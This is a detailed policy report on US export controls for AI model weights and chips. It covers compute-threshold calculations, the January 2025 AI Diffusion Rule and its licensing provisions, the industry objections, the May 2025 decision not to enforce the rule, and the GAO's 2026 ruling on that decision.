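6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's training run used 38% of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. This is almost four times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

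Now take a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26

It is slightly smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, but it exceeds the threshold because its developer used three times as much data.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters to process each token, so the formula's result depends on which parameters are counted. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations if all the parameters are counted, but 1.2 × 10^25, well below the American threshold, if only the 100 billion are. The second figure is the better estimate of the operations performed, but the order did not specify how to count them.

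It also did not say which stages of training count. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text (pre-training) and then fine-tune it to follow instructions and perform particular tasks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommended counting only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total compute at the time, and many companies may fine-tune the same model. Developers used far more compute on later stages in 2025 and 2026. A recital to the EU's AI Act, by contrast, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the count. Anderljung and colleagues had noticed a related problem with open-weight models. One company could release a model below the threshold, and another could train it further until the combined total exceeded the threshold.

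### The case for counting operations

The argument for treating training compute as a sign of danger has three links. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its training compute grows. Models with lower error tend to perform better on practical tasks. Better performance makes a model more useful to someone planning an attack, and it leads more people to rely on the model, so its failures do more harm. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these links is perfect and describe compute as a "very crude proxy" for risk.

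Supporters defend the compute threshold mainly because it is practical. A developer can calculate compute from its plans before training starts, when there is no model to test. A cloud provider can check the figure from the use of its machines without seeing the model or the data. The threshold is also difficult to cheat. A company could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping most of its abilities, but with a given training method it cannot cut compute without making the model worse.

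Compute thresholds also exclude small developers because compute costs money. Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed that an H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, that training achieves 40% of this speed, and that an hour on the chip costs $2. Reaching 10^26 operations then takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs about $69 million. Clark added 50% for failed runs and other problems, for a total of $104 million. Reaching the European threshold would cost about $10 million, and Clark predicted that it would apply to more companies than regulators expected.

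Scott Wiener, a California state senator, used the same reasoning to defend a state bill that combined the 10^26 threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million. Wiener called the threshold "a clear way to exclude" models that evidence had shown to be harmless, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*

This protection weakens over time. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million would cost about $19 million five years later. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper whose contributors generally favour using compute to regulate AI, warns that progress in hardware and software will erode many such measures.

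Heim and Koessler therefore wanted regulators to use compute only as a first filter. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would mostly determine its other obligations. Precautions could apply from the start if the developer could drop them after showing that the model was safe. The EU's AI Act similarly lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The American reporting rule also fits their proposal fairly well, since reporting takes little effort if the model turns out to be harmless. An export licence is a much heavier requirement. Their argument would support one only if the threshold were high enough to affect just a handful of wealthy companies, or if developers could avoid it by producing evidence about the model itself.

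### The objections

Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no government had justified the compute threshold it chose. Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, noted that larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but that these problems appear far below 10^25 operations. No model in use had reached 10^26. The threshold therefore depended on a forecast that new dangers would appear around that point, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities emerge at which scale. They can forecast a model's average prediction error much better than its ability to find software vulnerabilities.

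Hooker also collected cases of small models beating large ones. Between 2022 and 2024, the best score on a public leaderboard for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77%. Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. However, this comparison is of model size, while the legal trigger was the number of training operations. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND estimate, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon 180B about 3.8 × 10^24. Hooker's point still holds, since the smaller model won with about a fifth of the compute, but the gap in compute is much narrower than the gap in parameters.

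The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, gave a similar example in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report commissioned under the executive order. Llama 3 8B beat the older Llama 2 70B on several tests, even though only the older model had the "tens of billions of parameters" required by the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Meta had trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8 × 10^23 operations, nearly the same amount of compute as Llama 3 8B. The example is good evidence against regulating by parameter count but weak evidence against regulating by compute. NTIA concluded that operation counts give rough estimates of capability and could serve as a first step in choosing models for closer study.

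Improvements made after pre-training are a harder problem. Developers can let a model reason at length before it answers, give it a search engine, or have it produce many answers and choose the best. Research cited by both Hooker and Heim and Koessler found that such improvements could be equivalent to increasing training compute 5 to 20 times. A model trained with 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26 or more, while its official count would hardly change. The count also doesn't show whether a developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests or left it without safeguards.

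Heim and Koessler suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower to leave room for such gains. They also expected the same techniques to help larger models at least as much, so the models with the most compute would remain the most capable. That answer works if the government mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival, but less well if the danger starts at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Better methods will let models reach that level with less and less compute.

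By 2024 one model, xTrimoPGLM, had exceeded the lower threshold for biology by a factor of about six without seeming clearly more dangerous than its predecessors, according to Hooker. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure that compute thresholds made sense for specialised biological tools, for which data quality matters much more and the link between compute and capability is less well established.

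Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, objected by asking what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model above the threshold, ABC News reported. Under a reporting rule, the developer would file a report. The objection would be stronger against a licensing rule, which would let officials delay or refuse the model's export.

Hooker proposed replacing the fixed number with a threshold that changes each year, set at a percentile of the models released, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper that draws on Hooker's essay, also recommended moving thresholds and clearer rules for counting operations. A moving threshold would keep regulators' attention on the leading models, but it would be awkward in export law. Exporters need to know on the day of shipment whether a file is on the list, so BIS would have to publish a new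 figure each year. It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler point out that more efficient training methods are a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips and evidence that existing models are safe are reasons to raise it.

### Why security analysts focused on weights

Compute could help a government choose which models to regulate, but not which part of a model to protect. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, argued for concentrating on the weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and government specialists. The weights combine everything expensive about a model: the computing power, data and research that went into training it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid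 those costs. They would need only enough computing power to run the model, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, and a description of its architecture, which they might be able to work out from the weights.

Weights are also easier to guard than architectures or training data. Many employees need to know a model's architecture, and an engineer can remember it and take that knowledge to a new job. Developers get much of their training data from public websites. But few employees need to copy the full weights, so a company can keep the weights behind interfaces that resist copying.

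RAND adds that the size of the files makes theft easier to detect. If a company limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, copying a terabyte takes more than nine days instead of minutes. Export licensing cannot replace the measures RAND recommends to companies, because it covers only transfers that a company makes on purpose, such as installing a model in a foreign data centre, where the weights may be easier to steal.

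None of this helps once a developer has published the weights, so RAND left open-weight models out of its study. NTIA considered whether the government should restrict their publication. In July 2024, after reviewing 332 public comments, it recommended against restrictions for the time being because the evidence did not establish that they were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to measure how long open-weight models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones. Officials would have roughly that long to act, because a restriction works best before anyone has released an open model with the ability in question. NTIA also warned that the success of restrictions would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones.

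## The January 2025 control on model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of closed models trained with the most compute to its control list but did not control open-weight models. The rule, published two days later as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was an interim final rule, so it took legal effect at once while BIS still collected comments. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and until 15 January 2026 to meet its security conditions for storing weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS later told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to start on 15 May, so the control on weights never bound developers in practice.

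A rival that copies a model's code and architecture still cannot use the model without its weights. BIS assumed that countries of concern might obtain or reconstruct the code. To produce their own weights, they would need thousands of advanced chips running for months. BIS therefore used one rule to restrict both weights, which would give rivals finished models, and chips, which would let them train equivalents.

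### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 operations or more. In the technical notes, BIS defined parameters as any value learned during training. It defined operations as the arithmetic of pre-training and all later training, such as fine-tuning, but excluded data collection and selection. This settled which stages of training count, a question the 2023 executive order had left open. BIS worked through a single-layer network as an example and arrived at 6ND, the estimate developers already used.

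Some cases remained unclear. The notes refer to the operations that training requires, so the developer of a mixture-of-experts model would probably have counted only the parameters the model uses for each token. The notes don't mention reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many trial answers and learns from the best ones. But BIS asked for the operations in "all steps" of training, which probably includes producing those answers.

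BIS gave reasons for choosing 10^26, which the executive order had not done. BIS thought that a control on less heavily trained models would be ineffective, because companies already stored the weights of such models around the world and foreign developers offered them too. Government experts also expected models trained with 10^26 operations to make dangerous activities much easier. Hooker had criticised forecasts of this kind, and BIS published no test results to support this one. The threshold was roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models at the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, so it affected no existing model. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they became available.

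Developers also train models on text written by other models. This could have left a gap in the control, because a developer could spend most of its compute on one model and then use that model's output to train a second with much less. BIS closed the gap with a rule for synthetic data. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. Unless the other model's weights were public, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it.

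Suppose a company trains a large closed model with 8 × 10^25 operations, uses another 0.2 × 10^25 to generate half of a smaller model's training text with it, and trains the smaller model with 3 × 10^25. The smaller model's total is 1.12 × 10^26, so the entry covers it even though neither training run reached the threshold. If the company had published the large model's weights, the total would have been only 3.2 × 10^25. The developer never had to count an operation twice. If several unpublished models had generated the data, the developer added the training operations of only the one with the highest count.

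The rule for synthetic data could also cover very small models. For example, a start-up might have trained a model from scratch with 10^22 operations, a fifth of them on answers from a closed model above the threshold. Read literally, the rule required the start-up to add the larger model's entire training run, which put its own model above 10^26. The start-up might not have known this, because developers often keep their training compute secret.

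### The licence requirement and the 18 partners

Section 742.6(a)(13) of the EAR required a licence to send these weights to any country, including close allies. BIS made the requirement worldwide because a thief can copy weights and immediately send them anywhere. It also noted that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips.

Officials would review applications under a presumption of denial if the end user, or its ultimate parent company, was headquartered outside the United States and 18 partners. The partners were 10 of the 27 EU member states (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden) and eight others: the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS chose places whose governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology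 and whose companies would use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. It left out Poland, India, Israel, Singapore and Brazil.

BIS justified the presumption of denial by the potential consequences of a single mistake. A terrorist organisation that obtained the weights once could have the model's full capabilities permanently, and stopping further copies from spreading would be difficult.

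The regulation and its preamble, in which BIS explained the rule, did not quite match. In one passage of the preamble, BIS described a presumption of denial for every application. In another, it described a presumption of approval for the listed destinations and denial for all others. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) summarised the policy in this second way. Under the regulation itself, the policy depended on where the end user had its headquarters, and there was no presumption for end users headquartered in the listed destinations. Since the regulation is the binding text, a company's home country mattered more than where the developer sent the weights.

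### License Exception AIA

BIS created a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), so many transfers to partner-country companies would not have needed a licence application. AIA was the only exception available for ECCN 4E091. BIS expected the whole rule, including the part on chips, to add about 800 submissions to its workload.

A developer could send controlled weights under AIA if the recipient met three conditions. The recipient or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in the United States or a partner country. The recipient also had to be located outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and it had to store the weights in a facility that met BIS's security standards. The facility could be in a non-partner country, so a German company could have installed a controlled model in a secure data centre in Brazil. BIS allowed this partly because American developers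 might need to store their models abroad to serve foreign customers well.

The security standards came from three paragraphs of BIS's data centre guidelines. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of most of the rule, reproduces these paragraphs. The facility had to meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified data held by commercial cloud providers, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The core server areas could have no windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

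The operator had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave access to them. If the permitted rate would let somebody extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. For a one-terabyte model, this API restriction would apply to any interface faster than about half a megabit per second.

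The operator also had to vet staff. It had to deny unescorted access to people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country, or for an organisation on the Entity List. People who had worked for any other organisation headquartered in those places needed additional checks. The operator also had to run a programme to detect insider threats.

BIS used these export licensing conditions to reduce the risk of theft after a lawful transfer, but the conditions protected only the copies that a developer sent abroad under the exception. They did not apply to weights kept in an ordinary data centre in Texas, because storing them there was not an export, and those copies could have been an easier target for spies.

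### Employees

BIS classified weights as technology, so its deemed export rule applied to them. Without an exemption, an American developer would have needed a licence before a researcher on a work visa could handle the weights. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, so this would have disrupted the developers whose lead BIS wanted to preserve.

BIS exempted the "permanent regular employees" of companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States or a partner country. The EAR's definition broadly covers people employed for at least a year and some long-term contract staff who work full time under the company's direction, so it probably excludes a student on a three-month placement. Nationality made no difference, so a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at an American developer, or at a British company in London, qualified.

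The exemption fitted awkwardly with the vetting rules for storage abroad. Those rules would have barred a former employee of the Chinese government from entering a British data centre unescorted if it held controlled weights under AIA, but the entry would not have stopped the same person from working directly with those weights at the developer's office in California.

### Weights trained abroad

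Foreign developers train models on chips made with American technology, so a control that covered only weights from the United States would have left a large gap. BIS therefore added a foreign direct product rule for weights in section 734.9(l). The rule treated a data centre as a plant, the chips and servers inside as "major components" of that plant, and the weights as its product. Weights above the threshold were subject to the EAR if the equipment was subject to the EAR and matched one of the listed descriptions of advanced computing items.

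Suppose a French company had trained a model in Sweden with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The chips would have been subject to the EAR under the older foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which BIS extended to every destination at the same time. The weights would have been subject to the EAR because those chips produced them. The company could have moved a copy to its London office under AIA if the data centre there met the security conditions. To sell a copy to a Brazilian customer, it would have needed a US licence, even though the company is French and the weights were never in the United States, and officials would have started from a presumption of denial.

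A foreign developer could not free a controlled model from the rule by fine-tuning or compressing it on unlisted chips. The rule would not have applied to a developer that used only chips outside BIS's jurisdiction from the start, but BIS considered it impossible to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips.

### Published weights and the rising threshold

ECCN 4E091 did not cover published weights, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. This followed from the EAR's general exclusion of published technology, but BIS also gave policy reasons for it. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the compute threshold. It also judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks for the time being, because small research groups could study the models' safety and small companies could build products such as translation applications. BIS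 said it would keep monitoring the risks.

A developer would have needed a licence to send closed weights to one hospital in India, but not to post them online for anyone to download, including the Chinese army. Even the guidelines for approved data centres, as reproduced by AGORA, did not prevent the intentional publication of weights. But under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, technology counts as published only if people can pass it on without restriction. A developer that let people download its weights but forbade them to share the file might not have met this condition.

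BIS saw little point in controlling a closed model if anyone could download a better one. The entry therefore excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model. Capability comparisons used "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", and the estimate of operations assumed the most efficient published training methods. BIS wrote that the required number of operations should not fall as methods improved.

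Suppose a company publishes a model, and a developer would need 2 × 10^26 operations to match its benchmark scores. The effective threshold rises to 2 × 10^26, and the entry no longer covers any closed model trained with fewer operations. A year later, researchers publish a better method that would achieve the same scores with 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The threshold stays at 2 × 10^26, so a model that has become free to export does not come back under control.

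Hooker had proposed a threshold that changes with the models released. BIS's version could only rise, and only when someone published a sufficiently capable model. The publisher's nationality didn't matter, so a Chinese company could have raised the American threshold by releasing a strong model. This had some logic, because after such a release China would have gained little from stealing a weaker American model.

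The threshold rose because of capability, but exporters still had to compare the number of operations used to train each model. BIS's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), described the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful than the most advanced open-weight models", but the regulation gave a different result in some cases. In the example, a developer with secret training methods might use 1.5 × 10^26 operations to build a closed model much better than the published one, and export it without a licence. A less efficient developer might use 2.5 × 10^26 operations to build a worse model and still need a licence.

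Exporters could classify their own models using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if those bodies issued any. Otherwise they could ask BIS for a classification. The regulation did not name the benchmarks or explain how to combine them, so without guidance an exporter could not easily have worked out the current threshold.

BIS also left closed models built from published ones outside the entry if the additional training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the raised threshold, whichever was higher. With a threshold of 2 × 10^26, the allowance would be 5 × 10^25. A company could then add 4 × 10^25 operations of training to a published model trained with 2 × 10^26 and export the result without a licence under the entry. If it added 6 × 10^25, it would need one. The preamble gave the fixed allowance as 2 × 10^25, but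 this was probably an error, since the regulation's figure is exactly a quarter of the original threshold.

### Remote access and cloud computing

BIS placed no new restrictions on using controlled models through applications or APIs. It wanted foreign users to benefit from the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. Under its guidelines for approved data centres, it would restrict API access, or chip rentals for running models, only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

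A customer who rents chips to train a model, however, normally receives the weights at the end. BIS's new red flag for cloud providers applied when they helped to train a model above the threshold for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the United States and the 18 partners. The preamble gives the example of an American subsidiary of a foreign company. If the subsidiary rents chips in the United States and receives the weights there, no export has taken place. But it could send the weights to its parent within minutes, and the cloud provider might then have aided and abetted a violation.

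The provider therefore had to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer that a licence was required. The provider could go ahead if the customer credibly answered that the weights would stay in the United States.

BIS was stricter with companies that received American chips abroad. Companies that bought chips under AIA had to certify that they would not, without permission, rent them out to train models above the threshold for companies based outside the listed places. Approved data centre operators accepted the same limit. They also could not train such models themselves outside the listed places, although they could fine-tune an existing one there with up to 25% of its original training operations, according to AGORA's copy. BIS was thus using a list entry, ECCN 4E091, to define an end-use control on chips.

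### The chip allocations

For chips, BIS divided the world into three groups. Companies based in the United States and the 18 partners could generally receive advanced chips there without a licence, while BIS continued to presume denial for Macau and the D:5 countries. Every other country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval until a country had used its allocation and deny applications after that, but a government that gave security assurances could have its allocation doubled. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the allocation. Approved data centre operators had separate limits. Those from the United States and partner countries had to keep at least 75% of their controlled computing power within that group and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside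 it. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* included a dashboard showing how much of its allocation each country had used.

These limits would not have stopped a company outside the partner countries from training a model above the threshold for weights. At 40% of their full 16-bit speed, 50,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about two months. An Indian company that obtained India's entire allocation could have trained such a model at home, unless the licences for its chips forbade it. The control on weights would have applied only when the company sent a copy abroad or transferred one to another company in India.

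### One model in five cases

The hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, so it was above the threshold. Suppose that its developer is a Californian company that keeps the weights closed, that no published model has raised the threshold, and that the whole rule is in force as BIS wrote it.

| Case | Result | Deciding fact |
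|---|---|---|
| The developer sends the weights to a British firm's data centre in Britain | No licence needed under AIA | The firm's headquarters and the security of the data centre |
| The developer sends the weights to the Tokyo office of an Indian-headquartered firm | Licence needed; presumption of denial | The firm's headquarters |
| The developer sends the weights to a Chinese firm in China | Licence needed; presumption of denial | The firm's headquarters |
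| A Chinese citizen employed by the developer works with the weights in California | No licence needed | The employee's permanent job and the employer's headquarters |
| A Brazilian company sends queries to the model through an API | No licence needed | The weights stay with the developer |

The British firm could still use AIA if it kept the weights in a secure data centre in Brazil. It could not use AIA for its office in Shanghai, because China is in Country Group D:5. The developer would have to apply for a licence to send the weights there, and it's unclear how officials would review the application. If they went by destination, as BIS did in the preamble, they would presume denial. Under the regulation itself, the review policy depended only on headquarters, so no presumption applied to a British firm.

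If the Indian firm in the Tokyo case had set up a separate Japanese company, that company would not have qualified for AIA. AIA's wording could be read to include it, because it covered entities with their own headquarters "or" their ultimate parent's in a listed place, but BIS ruled out that reading in the preamble. Its licensing policy also presumed denial for any company with an ultimate parent outside the listed places. The Indian and Chinese firms therefore faced the same presumption for weights, although BIS treated India far more generously than China on chips.

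The employee in California could work with the weights at the office, but taking them to Beijing on a laptop would be an ordinary export to China. The Brazilian company could use the model remotely for any lawful purpose. A company in China could do the same under this rule, subject to the older clauses on weapons and military intelligence. If the Brazilian company wanted its own copy of the weights, perhaps to avoid sending medical records abroad, the developer would need a licence, and officials would review the application with a presumption of denial.

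The model is the same in all five cases, so its training compute cannot explain the different results. Compute determined whether the entry applied, but BIS had also put end-user tests inside this list-based control. Once the entry applied, the result depended on whether the weights moved and on who received them: where the recipient and its parent had their headquarters, where the recipient was located, how secure its data centre was and who worked there.

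These tests were easier for exporters to apply than most of the clauses in Part 744, which often depend on a customer's plans. A developer can look up where a company is headquartered and ask for an assessor's certificate. But the location of a company's headquarters is a poor indicator of the risk it poses. An Indian hospital chain faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese arms manufacturer, while a British firm that secretly helped a foreign missile programme could have met every condition of AIA. The missile clause would still have applied to that firm, but the developer would have needed a licence only if it knew about the missile work or BIS had sent it a notice.

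## Objections and the May 2025 decision not to enforce

Most critics of the AI Diffusion Rule attacked its limits on chips, and few discussed model weights. The chip limits would have cut into sales companies were already making around the world, while no existing model had reached the threshold for weights.

### The dispute over chips

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the cloud company Oracle, criticised a draft of the rule in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), about a week before BIS released it. He argued that cloud providers use large numbers of AI chips for harmless work such as detecting bank fraud. He said data centres big enough to train frontier models draw too much power to be hidden, so BIS could have regulated those few sites. He also objected to requiring commercial data centres to meet FedRAMP High, a security standard written for government data.

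Nvidia, which sells most of the affected chips, called the rule a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move* (2025) reports that two trade groups for chip makers and their suppliers complained to President Biden. Nvidia's complaint about secrecy was partly fair, since the rule took effect before BIS had collected comments.

The European Commission objected on the day of the rule's release. The limits applied to 17 of the 27 member states, and two commissioners said that the European Union was an economic opportunity for the United States and posed no security risk. In February Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that the limits would push excluded countries, including Switzerland, Poland, Singapore, India and Israel, towards Chinese suppliers, GeekWire reported. But he wanted to keep the rule's main security provisions,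 according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft chief urges Trump to scrap two-tier AI export policy*. In April seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw the rule, also arguing that buyers would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes.

The AI developer Anthropic defended the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It answered the argument about Chinese substitutes with figures on Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. Huawei's newest chip did half as much arithmetic per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and only about a fifth of the units produced of an earlier Huawei chip were free of defects. Anthropic also argued that Chinese companies bought American chips through shell companies in third countries, and that only a worldwide licence requirement could stop this. It wanted BIS to tighten the rule by lowering the 1,700-chip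 limit on orders exempt from the country allocations. It opposed even a temporary pause, because Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips before the May deadline.

Nvidia replied that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", according to Newsio's *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling tall tales* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said China was "not behind". Both companies had money at stake, since Nvidia wanted to sell chips everywhere and Anthropic competed for a limited supply of them.

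Much of the disagreement was about how soon Huawei could supply the rest of the world. If it needed many years, the limits would have cost American companies sales without winning China many customers, but if it needed two or three, excluded countries had good reason to start building on Chinese technology. Anthropic's figures support the longer estimate for 2025 but provide little evidence about later years. Glueck and Anthropic were partly talking about different chips when they discussed smuggling. A large data centre run by an American company is hard to hide, but a smuggler can buy through a small company that nobody is watching.

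Some participants wanted to repair the rule. In March, OpenAI proposed that the government update it but keep three tiers of countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, also recommended a revised system of tiers. CNAS (2025), another think tank, asked BIS to keep the requirement that cloud providers check who was using frontier-scale computing power, if necessary by making it a condition of chip licences.

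### The dispute over weights

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sent BIS an objection that applied directly to weights. It argued that American developers need users around the world, both for their data and for the revenue that funds further research, so any barrier to the spread of models would slow American progress. This would be a serious objection to a ban on foreign use, but BIS had not restricted remote access. A developer could still collect revenue and usage data from a Brazilian company through an API, and would lose only customers who insisted on holding their own copy of the weights and could not get a licence.

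The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, urged BIS in its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) to consider progress in algorithms and developers' computing outside pre-training when writing and updating such rules. ECCN 4E091 counted the computing used in pre-training and later training, but not the computing that a finished model uses to reason through a question. MIRI's comment is dated 14 May, the day after BIS announced it would abandon the rule.

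Some opponents of the rule accepted part of the case for controlling frontier models. Glueck agreed that the United States must control the development of models that might lead to artificial general intelligence in other countries, and the use of AI to design weapons of mass destruction. He suggested rules aimed at high-risk uses and at a list of restricted users of very large numbers of chips. Anthropic recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", without specifying which weights or defending the 10^26 threshold. The weights control therefore had few determined opponents, but nobody with much influence argued for keeping it on its own when the government turned against the chip limits.

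### The announcement of 13 May 2025

BIS issued its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), two days before companies had to start complying with the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS planned to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and promised a replacement later, but gave no date for either.

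BIS justified the decision by saying that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Critics had made these arguments about chips. BIS did not mention model weights in its press release, so it gave no specific reason for dropping that control.

The department wrote on its website that it had "announced" a rescission, but in a PDF version dated a day earlier it wrote that it had "initiated" one. Neither version amended the regulations. In *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*, the law firm Baker McKenzie advised clients that the regulations remained unchanged but that ECCN 4E091 had "effectively been removed". The entry was still in the regulations a year later.

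### In the code but not enforced

If an American developer had sent a Brazilian company the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations in August 2025 without a licence, it would have violated the EAR as written, even though BIS had said it would take no action. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring an export control case. A later administration could therefore have tried to prosecute, and the developer would have answered that it had relied on a public announcement. The Brazilian company would also have been at risk, because General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from using, storing or passing on an item subject to the EAR if they know it was exported illegally.

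Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they can take effect, and Congress can then vote to overturn them. The Commerce Department argued that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion, and that the rescission was still at an early stage.

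GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, because the department had taken none of the formal steps towards it. But GAO's decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the refusal to enforce was final and counted as a rule. GAO contrasted the case with a 12-month grace period for student loans, when the government suspended penalties for missed payments. Those borrowers still owed the money and the interest, whereas the Commerce Department had set aside the licence requirements for everyone with no plan to restore them. The department had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made it hard to argue that only its own staff were affected.

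GAO concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the Commerce Department should have submitted its May 2025 non-enforcement announcement to Congress. GAO could not force the department to do so or make BIS enforce the rule. For developers, GAO's decision mostly confirmed that they were relying on a promise from officials rather than a change in the law.

The announcement also cast doubt on an older control. Since November 2023 BIS had required a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they operated. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into the same section as its new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the new requirement, exporters asked whether it had dropped the old one too. BIS did not answer until 31 May 2026, when it said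 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it had not. It added that the guidance did not require "bona fide" data centre operators to stop using chips they already had. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS did not define the term.

### The guidance on training AI models

BIS published three guidance documents with the press release. One warned companies about using Chinese AI chips, and the other two concerned American chips that might help to train Chinese models. In a policy statement on training, BIS (2025) described three activities that may require a licence:

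- exporting, reexporting or transferring advanced chips or servers to a company, such as a foreign cloud provider, that will use them for the training
- changing the end use or end user of such equipment when it is already abroad
- supporting the training as a US person, for instance under a service contract.

In each case the requirement applies only if the company or person knows that the training is for, or on behalf of, a party headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. They must also know that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence end use or end user. Having a Chinese customer does not trigger the requirement by itself. As elsewhere in the EAR, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge.

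The Bureau of Industry and Security was interpreting existing clauses, whose country lists don't fully match the guidance. Libya, for example, is in Country Group D:5, but the military-intelligence clause, § 744.22, does not cover it, so a cloud provider that trained a model for Libyan military intelligence would not need a licence under that clause. The chemical and biological weapons clause applies worldwide, so the provider would need a licence if it knew that the model would help make nerve gas. For China, the guidance covers both kinds of use.

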